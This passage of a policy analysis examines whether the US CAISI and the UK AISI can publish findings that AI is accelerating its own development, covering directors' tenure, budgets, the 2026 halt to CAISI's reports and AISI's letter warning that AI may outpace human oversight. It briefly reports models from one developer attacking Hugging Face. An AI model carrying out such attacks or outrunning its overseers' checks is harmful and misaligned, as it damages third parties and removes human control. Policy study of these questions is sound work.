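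Leung was also helping to make the policy that a finding that AI had begun to speed up its own development might upset. When she stepped back, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building up AISI and for establishing "AI Growth Zones", areas where the government encourages data centres. Someone who has advised a prime minister to build on AI will find it awkward to tell him that the basis for that advice has changed, though she may do it anyway. And if Leung had said in public that there was no cause for alarm, outsiders couldn't have known whether she was speaking as AISI's head of research or as a member of the prime minister's team.

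Outsiders also cannot see what someone with private access tells the prime minister. Leung held both jobs for about 13 months, and outsiders cannot tell how often she warned the prime minister about self-acceleration, or whether she did at all.

In September 2026, Leung gave up both full-time posts for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, with a part-time fellowship at Stanford, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government said it would appoint a new adviser to the prime minister in due course. AISI's public letter came two months later. Leung still had roles at AISI and in government, and other things had changed by then, including METR's estimate, so the loss of a direct link to the prime minister may not be why AISI wrote the letter.

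### What a head can do to a finding

An official who wanted to weaken a finding about self-acceleration could do so long before it was written, by choosing which tests the institute runs. If a dozen specialists spend the next quarter on hacking tests and never look at a developer's training records, there will be no finding. Short tenures can have the same effect without any bad intent. METR needed 11 weeks with Anthropic's data. If Fall had begun a similar study on his first day at CAISI, and the developer had opened its files at once, he would have had about two weeks left to get it published.

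Next she chooses the threshold, which she can do after seeing the estimate unless she has already published one. With METR's estimate of 1.9, a threshold of 1.5 would probably give the institute grounds to announce a speedup, while a threshold of 2 would let it call the result inconclusive.

Once there is a draft, she can hold it for another review. Each delay may be reasonable, but a model that was new when the tests began may be obsolete by the time a third reviewer replies. She also decides what her superiors hear. A minister will read the rest of a one-page briefing differently if it opens with "probably about twice as fast" than if it opens with "estimates vary widely", though both are true.

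Two kinds of job protection might make an institute's head more willing to announce findings that politicians won't welcome. One is a fixed term during which nobody can remove her without a good reason. The other is the status of a career civil servant, whom politicians can't simply dismiss for giving unwelcome advice.

| What the head controls | What a protected fixed term would do | What civil service status would do |
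|---|---|---|
| Choice of tests | Give her time to begin a long study and finish it | Let staff carry a study through a change of director |
| Thresholds | Let her publish one early and still be there when a model reaches it | Not much |
| Holding or clearing a text | Remove the fear of dismissal, if the last word is hers | Protect staff who object internally, but give them no right to publish |
| Briefing upward | Make blunt advice safer for her | Make it safer for everyone below her too |

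A fixed term does little to protect a director unless the law also bars dismissal without a good reason. Directors of the FBI have ten-year terms, but Trump dismissed James Comey less than four years into his. Congress could bar the dismissal of CAISI's director without a good reason, but in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. CAISI's director is a more junior official, so a court might rule differently.

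Civil service status gives a British official reasonable confidence that she can bring a minister bad news and keep her job, but it also requires her to keep official information confidential unless she has permission to release it. If the director's post at AISI is a civil service one, as de Zoete's earlier posts were, it protects him when he warns Burnham privately but helps little if Burnham wants the warning kept private. Neither protection would help much in Washington if the White House makes the final decision to publish, because it could ignore a director it couldn't fire.

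CAISI's directors have sometimes been ignored. In June 2026, the government blocked Anthropic's most capable models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds. Fall had reportedly been briefed on what the models could do, and CAISI seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline. But the decision resulted from a struggle among people with influence over the president, including the chief of staff and the treasury secretary, and the tests appear to have had little effect on it, according to Transformer. The following month, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the reporting of software vulnerabilities, and left CAISI out.

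### What the turnover proves

Burns's removal shows that the White House can replace CAISI's director in days, but not that anyone altered a finding about self-acceleration or anything else. Proving that would require an earlier draft with a different conclusion, a staff member who saw the change being made, or a CAISI result that appears in a developer's own documents but that CAISI left out of its version. No such evidence has surfaced.

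The timing suggests that appointments were not the main cause of CAISI's silence. Its public reports continued through the upheaval of April, and Fall was in office when the administration stopped them in June, so a vacancy can't have been the reason. AISI too had only an interim director for most of 2026, yet during that time its testers found vulnerabilities in new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both companies listed in their published documentation. Neither company listed any found by CAISI. That difference may reflect the size of the two institutes more than the courage of their directors, since Transformer put AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's.

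The staff who would do the measuring have also changed less than their leaders. Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models do what people intend, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July. The Associated Press mentions departures since then but doesn't say who left.

The turnover probably matters most for who wants the job next. Candidates know what happened to Burns and how long Fall stayed. A scientist who expects to bring the White House unwelcome news has good reason to stay away, and one who expects to get along with it has much less reason to. An exception might be someone who wouldn't greatly mind being fired because they are near the end of their career or have a professorship to go back to.

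## Does dependence on yearly budgets shape what they say?

A government that wanted an institute's director to keep quiet could threaten to cut the institute's budget. This might work even on a director who could return to a professorship if she lost her job, because the cut could hurt her staff. CAISI's budget depends on a yearly vote in Congress. AISI has a budget plan that runs to 2030, though its department can change it.

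### How much each institute has

CAISI received $10m in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, and the same amount in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The wording for 2026 was "up to" $10m, so Congress set a maximum but no minimum. CAISI also had $10m from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal agencies' technology. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) announced that award when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute. The think tank IFP, which calls the award a loan, says it was spread over 2025 and 2026. Adding half of it brings CAISI's 2026 funding to about $15m.

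DSIT (2025), the British science department's research spending plans, allocates AISI £66m for 2025/26 and then £60m a year for four years (£240m in total). A footnote describes this as enough to "maintain current operations". But £60m is 9% less than the 2025/26 budget, and inflation will reduce what it buys each year after that, while the department's total research budget is supposed to grow faster than inflation.

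Transformer reported in July 2026 that AISI had "almost six times" CAISI's funding, while the Associated Press put CAISI's budget in November at about one-eighth of AISI's. Both can be right because they seem to have used different figures. Transformer counted half of the loan and seems to have used the older British figure. At an assumed $1.33 to the pound, that compares £66m ($88m) with $15m, a ratio of 5.9. The Associated Press seems to have left out the loan and used the newer British figure, which compares £60m ($80m) with $10m, a ratio of eight. For the summer of 2026, the fairest comparison is probably £60m with $15m, a little over five times. By November the loan's two years had ended, and eight times was about right.

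### What a small budget can measure

IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84m a year to carry out all its tasks under the Action Plan that are relevant to readiness for advanced AI, and $26m for a minimal version. The larger sum is close to AISI's budget, partly because IFP checked its estimates against AISI's staffing.

Its method also gives a rough estimate of the staff and computing CAISI can afford now. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year and adds fixed percentages for overheads, contractors and computing. On those ratios, $15m pays for about 33 people and $1m of computing, and $10m pays for about 22 people. These aren't CAISI's actual staff numbers.

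If a study like METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic took eight specialists (an invented number), their time would cost CAISI about $600,000, which it could afford. But the study would take eight of its 33 (or 22) people away from testing new models for hacking and weapons risks, which is an explicit part of its mandate. Even a director with no fear of the White House could easily put off a study of self-acceleration until next year. AISI has more than three times the staff and could spare eight people much more easily, so staffing rather than politics may explain some of the difference between the two institutes.

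### How someone could use money as pressure

The speeds in this table are estimates.

| Route | Who could use it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| The yearly vote on CAISI's money | The White House, through its budget request, and appropriators in Congress | Several months to more than a year |
| Moving money between programmes | The Commerce Department and NIST; in Britain, the science department | Probably weeks |
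| The modernization loan | The fund's board while it was still paying out; afterwards, anyone who can set or waive repayments | At the next instalment or repayment |
| A hiring freeze | The president or a department | A day |
| Pay limits | Congress, and officials who can grant exceptions | Slow to change, but always in force |

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists two stages that a yearly budget request must pass before it reaches Congress. NIST aligns the request with the priorities of the administration and the Commerce Department at one stage, and with those of the White House and its budget office at the other. An institute that has to describe its work in terms of these priorities every year will probably learn which descriptions win approval.

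For 2027, the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding from $11m to $28m (IFP puts the figure at $27m), while seeking to cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844m to $729m. The slide on this increase lists AI innovation, the global adoption of American AI and American "marketplace dominance" first, and "assessing the state of AI progress" last. A study of self-acceleration would fit most naturally under that last item.

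A director who hopes for $28m has more to lose by annoying the White House than one who expects $10m whatever she does, even if nobody threatens her existing budget. The increase was far from certain, since the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Report* (2026) offered only "up to $15,000,000", part of which had to pay for a grant programme on AI chip security. With the loan gone, CAISI would have had no more money under that proposal than in 2026, and less to spend on testing.

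Congress had passed none of the regular spending bills for fiscal 2027 when the year began on 1 October. A stopgap law funded the government until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). That article is about military construction, but stopgaps normally cover every agency still waiting for its bill, so CAISI was probably still receiving about $10m a year in early December. The yearly vote is therefore a clumsy way to punish CAISI for a finding, because last year's budget continues when Congress can't agree on a new one.

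Moving money inside a department is quicker, but Congress has limited it. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* explained that the 2026 spending deal barred agencies from cutting a programme's money or staff by more than 5% without congressional approval. Five per cent of $10m is $500,000, which would cover between one and two specialists at the cost IFP gives, so the Commerce Department could do only a little damage this way.

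IFP says that about 70% of NIST's main research account is flexible and that the department has a reserve fund it could spend on new priorities. So the executive branch could also have given CAISI more money without waiting for Congress.

AISI has less protection than its four-year plan suggests. DSIT says its figures "should be treated as a guide", and that it may move money from investments that don't deliver what it expected to those that will "drive growth or deliver impact". Parliament votes on departments' budgets, and AISI is a directorate inside one. A minister could therefore trim it without a vote on AISI in particular. (If the department really has been scrapped, as UKTN reported, its successor presumably has the same freedom.)

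The loan is harder to assess. GSA, which announced it, wrote that the fund pays out money in stages and oversees projects throughout, so the fund's board could perhaps have held back an instalment. GSA called the award an investment and gave no repayment terms. In FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*, Democratic congresswoman Haley Stevens called it a "one-time grant". But in June 2026 her colleague Zoe Lofgren proposed and then withdrew an amendment on reimbursing loans. If CAISI had to repay all $10m from its ordinary budget, it would lose a full year's money, and anyone able to postpone the repayment would have some influence over CAISI.

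Presidents can freeze hiring immediately, as Trump did for most of the civilian government on the first day of his second term. Pay limits are less useful for punishing an institute, because they apply whether or not it has been troublesome. But they may do more than anything else in the table to keep CAISI from measuring self-acceleration. The top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was about $195,000 in 2025, and IFP thinks senior researchers would need more. NIST has some special powers to pay above that scale. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director who helps to manage CAISI, told the House in July that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector.

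### Congress's two offers

The U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), introduced on 18 June by the Republican Jay Obernolte and others, would write CAISI into law. The House science committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to none. The bill would authorise $20m a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so appropriators would still have to provide the money each year.

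Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient". He proposed $100m a year and then withdrew the amendment, along with another that would have removed a limit on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire. Transformer traces the $20m to a House rule that stops such bills from going above a ceiling set by the appropriators. The committee's chairman, Babin, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, said that he too wanted a higher figure. (According to the House Science Committee, members also gave CAISI the task of assessing trends in autonomous AI research and development, which none of its existing instructions mentions.)

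The $100m comes from the Great American AI Act, a much broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Cybersecurity Dive reports it as $300m over three years, with permission to pay some experts above the usual government limits. In July the draft still hadn't been introduced. Most Democrats opposed its plan to override many state AI laws, and Transformer thought this left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

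Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December.

### Britain's agreements with the companies it tests

AISI's £240m comes out of £2bn that the government set aside to carry out the AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That £2bn also includes up to £500m for the Sovereign AI unit, which arranged the Anthropic agreement of February 2025. So a plan to build up the AI industry funds the institute that might declare that AI is speeding up its own development, and the institute gets about half as much as the unit that makes deals with the developers could get.

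After the Anthropic agreement, ministers signed a memorandum with OpenAI in July 2025 and another with Google DeepMind that December. Both covered cooperation with AISI as well as economic aims.

Critics who want evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships, such as Heidy Khlaaf, can describe the conflict of interest without claiming that anyone is corrupt or that developers pay AISI. Suppose AISI found that Anthropic's models were rapidly speeding up the company's research. Ministers would have to decide whether to publish a worrying finding about a company whose products they hoped would improve public services and whose next investment they might want for Britain.

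The UK government's answer, as inferred from its February 2025 press release, is that one team makes the deals and another does the tests. That arrangement is reasonable but limited, because the same ministers were in charge of both teams.

The agreements may also help AISI, because a developer that hopes for government contracts has a reason to stay on good terms with the government's testers and might show them records it would otherwise keep to itself. AISI can't compel anyone to hand over training data, so such access could help it more than another few million pounds would.

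### Has money followed a finding?

CAISI's budget has hardly changed. It received $10m under Biden and $10m under Trump, before and after it got a new name and instructions. If politicians used the budget to control what CAISI said, it should have changed when CAISI's statements or the administration did. Neither Transformer's account of how the administration sidelined CAISI nor the Associated Press's reporting mentions anyone changing its funding in response to a finding.

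This is only moderately reassuring, because CAISI hasn't published a finding on self-acceleration that might have provoked a cut. The centre has also been hoping for an increase throughout its three years of flat funding.

The developers have been asking Congress to give CAISI more resources. Sam Altman of OpenAI went to Washington in June 2026 to argue for expanding the Commerce Department's testing programme and hiring more scientists, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). This is evidence against the idea that the industry wants CAISI to have too little money to find anything. But he was also asking lawmakers not to make companies get approval before they release a model, and The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* treats the two requests as a package. OpenAI would like a tester that is well funded but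 can't stop a release. If CAISI declared that AI was speeding up its own development, demands for compulsory approval would grow, and OpenAI might become less willing to support more funding for CAISI.

The need for funding can also push an institute towards alarm. At the July hearing, Obernolte said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, disclosed that week, "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission". He was arguing for about $100m a year. A director who wanted that money could reasonably conclude that frightening news helps with Congress, whatever its effect on the White House. Sceptics could fairly consider that motive if she made a declaration during budget season.

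The White House does not seem to have been withholding money to keep CAISI quiet. It asked for more than double CAISI's funding before the public reports stopped in June. Afterwards, Kratsios told Obernolte that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". He wanted to bring people into government to test and evaluate models, which a government can do without publishing anything. With $28m, CAISI might well be able to measure self-acceleration, but it would still need permission to tell the public.

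## Who decides what is published? The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI seems to have no published rule about who must approve a finding before the public sees it. Few people had reason to ask until June 2026, because the administration welcomed its reports. When NIST released the first report in September 2025, Howard Lutnick credited Trump's Action Plan and said the report made clear "that American AI dominates".

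### Five reports on Chinese models, none on American ones

CAISI appears to have published three evaluations of named models between its renaming in June 2025 and the halt a year later. All three were about Chinese models, and so were the two it published after the halt.

| Chinese model | When CAISI published | What it tested | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Performance, cost, security, censorship, adoption | Behind American models |
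| Kimi K2 Thinking | After the model's release in November 2025 | Hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics | The best Chinese model so far, but behind leading American ones |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Hacking and software engineering, among others | About eight months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | General capability, security, safeguards | Level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 |
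| Kimi K3 (jointly with AISI) | 23 July 2026 | Hacking | Well behind the best American models |

These reports include American models only for comparison. The first report compared the DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. By July 2026 the comparison had become less specific. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which it does not name, completed an average of 28.5 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 17 for Kimi K3.

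The institute published test results during the Biden administration, when OpenAI and Anthropic were the developers that had signed agreements with it. NIST still lists two accounts from that period of tests that the institute ran jointly with its British counterpart before models came out.

None of the five reports includes a test of whether a model can do AI research. The closest tests were of software engineering, which CAISI ran on Kimi K2 Thinking and later on DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model fixes bugs in existing programs. AI researchers do a good deal of this work, but they also have to decide which experiments are worth running.

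There are fairly innocent reasons for the lack of reports on American models. The Action Plan calls for published results only on Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are also open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so CAISI needed nobody's permission. It tests unreleased American models under agreements that promise the developers confidentiality. Officials have been freer about Chinese models than American ones, which one would expect if they were holding back out of fear, but also if they were simply following the plan and the agreements.

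Not all of the reports were favourable to the United States. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) judged its hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. That is a gap of four months, whereas in May CAISI had put the general American lead at about eight. The two figures measure different things, but a press office that wanted only good news would probably have preferred to leave out the four-month gap.

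Although these reports are about China, they include a government measure of the pace of American progress, which is their most useful part for anyone interested in self-acceleration. CAISI combines many test results into one score per model and charts the scores of the best American and Chinese models over time. Each 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. So if one model solves a task half the time (odds of one to one), a model 400 points better should solve it about 91% of the time (ten to one). If the American line became steeper, American AI would be improving faster on these tests. The chart couldn't show whether AI was the cause, any more than AISI's hacking trend could.

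### From the May removal to the June halt

In early May 2026, CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. White House officials then told it to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on AI, according to a June Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. Transformer noted that the Commerce Department gave no explanation when the text disappeared from its website. Nobody has reported that the officials objected to anything in the text. They may just have disliked CAISI announcing one testing system while they were designing another.

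Trump was due to sign the order in late May but abruptly postponed the signing after the White House had invited the heads of AI companies to the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the version Trump signed on 2 June as nearly identical to the May draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to other trusted partners, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14. The White House also added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult.

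The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a "classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government early access to them. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency run the process, and they consult the commerce secretary through NIST. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it.

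CAISI's name doesn't appear in the order. Neither does AI research automation, nor any ban on CAISI publishing its own work.

Trump followed it on 5 June with a memorandum on AI for the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He addressed it to 15 officials, not including the commerce secretary. Most of it is about getting the best models to soldiers and analysts quickly. But one paragraph gives the NSA and the director of national intelligence 120 days to write standard methods for testing AI, and has them submit these to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director "for review prior to publication, where appropriate". At the time those two were Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, who were also helping to manage CAISI. The paragraph doesn't apply to CAISI, but it does suggest that both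 men were used to the idea of reading a testing document before its publication.

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that officials including Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. CAISI could still test internally and work with other agencies. The Journal's sources were anonymous, and no written instruction has become public. When asked, a White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the halt. She said that many agencies were contributing to the president's agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

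### A halt with exceptions

CAISI published its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, about six weeks after the instruction to publish nothing. The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build the new system, so both reports came out while they were still building it. Either somebody made an exception for Chinese models or officials were already applying the instruction less strictly. The reports were approved quickly. CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2 nine days after finishing it on 8 July, and its report on Kimi K3 a week after the model came out.

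Then the evaluations seem to have stopped again. The two institutes updated the Kimi K3 report on 12 August, and it was still the newest CAISI evaluation on NIST's list in mid-August. On 8 November the Associated Press wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". This appears to be true of model evaluations, but it is too strong as a general claim, because CAISI's guidance on preparing for AI incidents was on NIST's website by mid-November.

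The timing makes the official reason for the halt look weak. According to The Next Web, a White House official said on 3 August that the voluntary framework for testing models was complete. If CAISI had to stop publishing only until then, it could have resumed in August. Carrying out the order could be seen as a continuing job, because it tells agencies to "maintain" the benchmarks as well as develop them, but then the halt would have no end date.

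Congress started asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press, and Senator Ted Budd had already written to Cairncross and Kratsios about it. There seems to have been no public answer.

### The framework that nobody outside may read

The new testing system is even less visible than CAISI's. In early August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part would see the framework. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarised a Politico story saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft and won at least one concession, that the government would leave their A/B tests alone. The White House was then still deciding what NIST, CAISI's parent agency, would do in the new system, and outsiders still don't know whether NIST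 has a real part in it.

Classification explains some of this secrecy. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) observed that the order makes the benchmarking process classified, but not the framework. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a White House spokesperson as saying that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone.

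The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It objected that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release models, and who could use them early, without oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The White House would dispute that it was choosing which companies could release models, since the order rules out compulsory licensing. Within two weeks the government handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) indicates that only a small part of the framework was made public.

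The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, and on 30 October the government refused that too. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the index that came with the refusal. Officials had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page:

- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an order on AI security from 24 May, which officials cited as the record covering the legal authority for the new system;
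- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, about which trusted partners could use a model before its release.

The government claimed exemptions for the framework, including one for national security. Its letter says that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". Three months earlier, the public defence had been that the White House did not want to broadcast unclassified material. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

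The lawsuit gives some idea of what would happen to a request for an unpublished CAISI study, although it isn't about self-acceleration and none of these records is a CAISI finding. An official could withhold the study as part of internal deliberations, a developer's confidential business information, or a matter of national security, and a court might need many months to decide whether the official was right.

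Congress may have more success. Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November, according to Law Street Media's *Who Doesn’t Like Stephen Miller?*, and from January the new committee chairs will be able to demand documents and testimony. Cairncross has also left, and his replacement could quickly withdraw the instruction, but there is no sign that she has.

### Two reasons for the same silence

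The instruction to halt CAISI's reports seems to have come from opponents of the people who wanted to win the race, whereas the pessimistic argument about the mandates implies that it would come from those people themselves. The Journal describes the June order as a victory for Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who had pushed for security to count for more in judging models. David Sacks, on the side of innovation, had warned that an overzealous testing process could slow the release of new models, whoever ran it. He was arguing for less testing, and nobody has reported that he also wanted CAISI to publish less.

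Bureaucratic rivalry may have mattered as much as either of those motives. Some officials told the Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations, and resented an order that seemed to give a new group the work CAISI already did. An agency is harder to push aside if it publishes respected reports.

The public hears nothing whether the cause is secrecy or the wish to win the race, but the cause affects what the president learns. If the wish to win keeps officials from studying self-acceleration, the president doesn't find out either. If the cause is secrecy, CAISI or the NSA can still study the subject, and the president may know a great deal that the public doesn't. The record from 2026 seems to fit secrecy better, because CAISI went on testing through the halt and the administration had asked Congress to more than double CAISI's funding. But the wish to win could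 still be the cause, because the testing may never have included AI research automation.

The remedies differ too. A president who stopped thinking of AI warnings as a hoax would make issuing a warning less of a political risk. But he might also decide that self-improving AI was the country's most important secret, and classify anything related to it.

Officials may get a hearing if they present self-acceleration as a threat to national security, as the more hopeful view holds. Doing so would fit CAISI's mandate, but it would also give their superiors the best reason to keep the finding secret. In June 2025 Lutnick told CAISI to lead "unclassified evaluations" of threats to national security, but within a year Trump had created a classified process, under other agencies, for the threat that worried his officials most. If officials instead present self-acceleration as a sign that America is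 winning, their superiors may let them publish, but few readers will take it as a warning.

Under the June order, Sacks's side got a voluntary system with a short review, and Cairncross's side got secret tests run by security agencies. The Journal's account mentions nobody in the government whose main concern was what the public would learn.

### Where a finding would go now

If CAISI's staff concluded that AI was speeding up research at an American developer, it is largely unclear what would happen to that finding.

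| Stage | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Developers cooperate by agreement and receive results in confidence | The developer hears first and can object |
| Commerce Department | Arvind Raman heads both CAISI and NIST and answers to Lutnick | Lutnick's office reads any draft that might make news |
| White House | CAISI officials were asked to report informally to an office there; officials there reportedly ordered the June halt | That office can stop a report on an American model |
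| Security agencies | The NSA's director decides which models are "covered"; the tests of hacking skills are classified | Officials extend that secrecy to other results from a covered model |
| The president | The Super Intelligence Force reports to him | He hears of a serious finding soon |
| The public | Two reports on Chinese models came out during the halt | A report on self-acceleration needs explicit approval |

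The guess about the security agencies is the weakest. The order classifies a process for assessing hacking skills. A study of how quickly a developer's researchers work doesn't assess those skills, so CAISI's lawyers could argue that the order doesn't cover it. But the order also lets the government accept "nondisclosure requirements" when it gets early access to a model. If the best evidence came from an unreleased model, those requirements might keep the evidence private even if nobody classified it.

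The finding could also reach the public by another route. The developer might publish its own figures, as Anthropic has, or a committee of Congress might ask the right question. The Kimi K3 report shows that CAISI and AISI can test a model together and put both names on the result, and a British co-author would make it harder for Washington to bury a joint finding. (It might also make Washington less keen on joint studies of American models.)

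The White House told the Associated Press in November that Trump had also commissioned a report on the risks of AI from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The AP gave no date for the report, and it isn't known whether it will cover self-acceleration. If it warned that self-acceleration had begun, the warning would be unusually convincing, because the council's co-chair, Sacks, distrusts the motives of developers who warn about AI.

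### What CAISI's silence tells a listener

It is at least as plausible that CAISI has no findings on self-acceleration as that it is withholding some. It had published nothing on the subject in the year before the halt, when nobody was stopping its reports, and it has few people to spare for a study like METR's. Semafor's *View* suggests something similar about the testing framework, that "there isn't a ball to hide yet", because the government knows less about AI safety than the companies do.

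But a listener can't tell which it is. Silence is weak evidence when an institute is merely discouraged from speaking, and CAISI's silence is even weaker evidence because other people can stop its reports. It should barely change her estimate of the chance that AI has passed some threshold, and she shouldn't take it as a sign that the government has investigated and found nothing to worry about.

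The lack of any reassurance from CAISI may even be slightly bad news. In July CAISI was allowed to publish two reports that rated Chinese models below American ones. The White House might also be glad to publish a finding that American AI was under control, and reluctant to publish the reverse. But the silence is very weak evidence, because it only counts if CAISI has done a study, and nothing suggests that it has.

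She would learn more from CAISI's next report on a Chinese model, if one appears. The July reports still included the chart with the line for American models. If a later report extended that line, she could check whether it was getting steeper without waiting for a government announcement. A chart without the line would mean someone had decided to remove it.

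## Does the British warning of November 2026 show that an institute can speak?

By late November 2026, CAISI seems to have gone four months without publishing a new model evaluation. De Zoete and Burnikell, who run AISI, told the British prime minister in a four-page letter dated Sunday 29 November that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Downing Street published the letter the next day. The letter is the closest either institute has come to announcing that AI is speeding up its own development, so it is the best available test of whether a government that wants growth will let its testers say something alarming.

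### What AISI told Burnham

In their main conclusion, the directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that on the present course AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", perhaps causing serious harm. Andy Burnham read that sentence, including the hedge, to a committee of MPs, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

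Their main reason for worry was research automation. Companies were using AI more and more to build their next models, and this trend was itself accelerating. The directors concluded that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". (The Straits Times attributes those words to the letter and the Associated Press attributes them to Burnham. Both may be right, since he was quoting from it.)

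In this passage, AISI was confident that the companies' use of AI was accelerating, but thought only that faster AI progress might follow.

In a technical primer published the same day, the AI Security Institute uses the strict definition of recursive self-improvement and writes that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. So the institute was not claiming that recursive self-improvement had started. It calls the future pace "uncertain" and adds that progress "could slow down as well as speed up".

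Inc. Russia gives the most detailed account of what the directors expected. They thought AI's part in building its successors might substantially speed up progress as early as 2027. But they called this a supposition, and wrote that they didn't know when the speed-up would come or how large it would be. They said that too few chips, too little new training data, and models' inability to make sense of ambiguous results on their own could slow progress.

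A shortage of chips would limit the speed-up. If a research project spends 30% of its time waiting for experiments to run, even agents that did everything else instantly couldn't make it more than about 3.3 times faster. thezvi reports that METR had seen no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. This is compatible with what AISI said, because METR was describing what it had observed at one company and AISI was listing what might go wrong later.

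The directors also warned that partial automation is dangerous. If agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, the company has to use other AI systems to check the work, and a mistake those systems miss can affect the next generation of models. According to AISI, each researcher at OpenAI was directing nearly six working days' worth of agent work every day, so even someone checking it full time would have to read nearly six days of work in one.

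On safety testing the letter is blunter. Current safety techniques have "significant limitations", the directors wrote, and there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for much more capable systems. They added that nobody knows a way to make completely sure that a model does what its developer intends, according to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a German summary. This is a fairly candid admission from an institute whose main job is testing models and their safeguards. (It is also a good argument for giving the institute more money, so a sceptic needn't be too impressed.)

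### Whose numbers they were

Burnham and AISI used these figures that week:

| Figure | Who produced it | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude led 26% of research tasks in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic | AISI, in the letter |
| AI plays a substantial part in more than 90% of research work | Anthropic | AISI, in the letter |
| Nearly six eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day, up from about half a day in early 2026 | OpenAI | AISI, in the letter |
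| Agent use in September worth about twice the researchers' pay, leaving out their stock | OpenAI | AISI, in the letter |
| The length of hacking task that models can finish alone doubles in under five months, down from eight | AISI | Burnham, as background to his remarks |
| More AI-assisted attacks on Britain in November than in the previous six months together | Reports to the National Cyber Security Centre | Burnham, to MPs |

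All the figures about research automation come from the developers, and AISI warned Burnham that many were internal estimates. AISI's own figure is about hacking. ITPro adds that the strongest models released since February were improving at hacking even faster.

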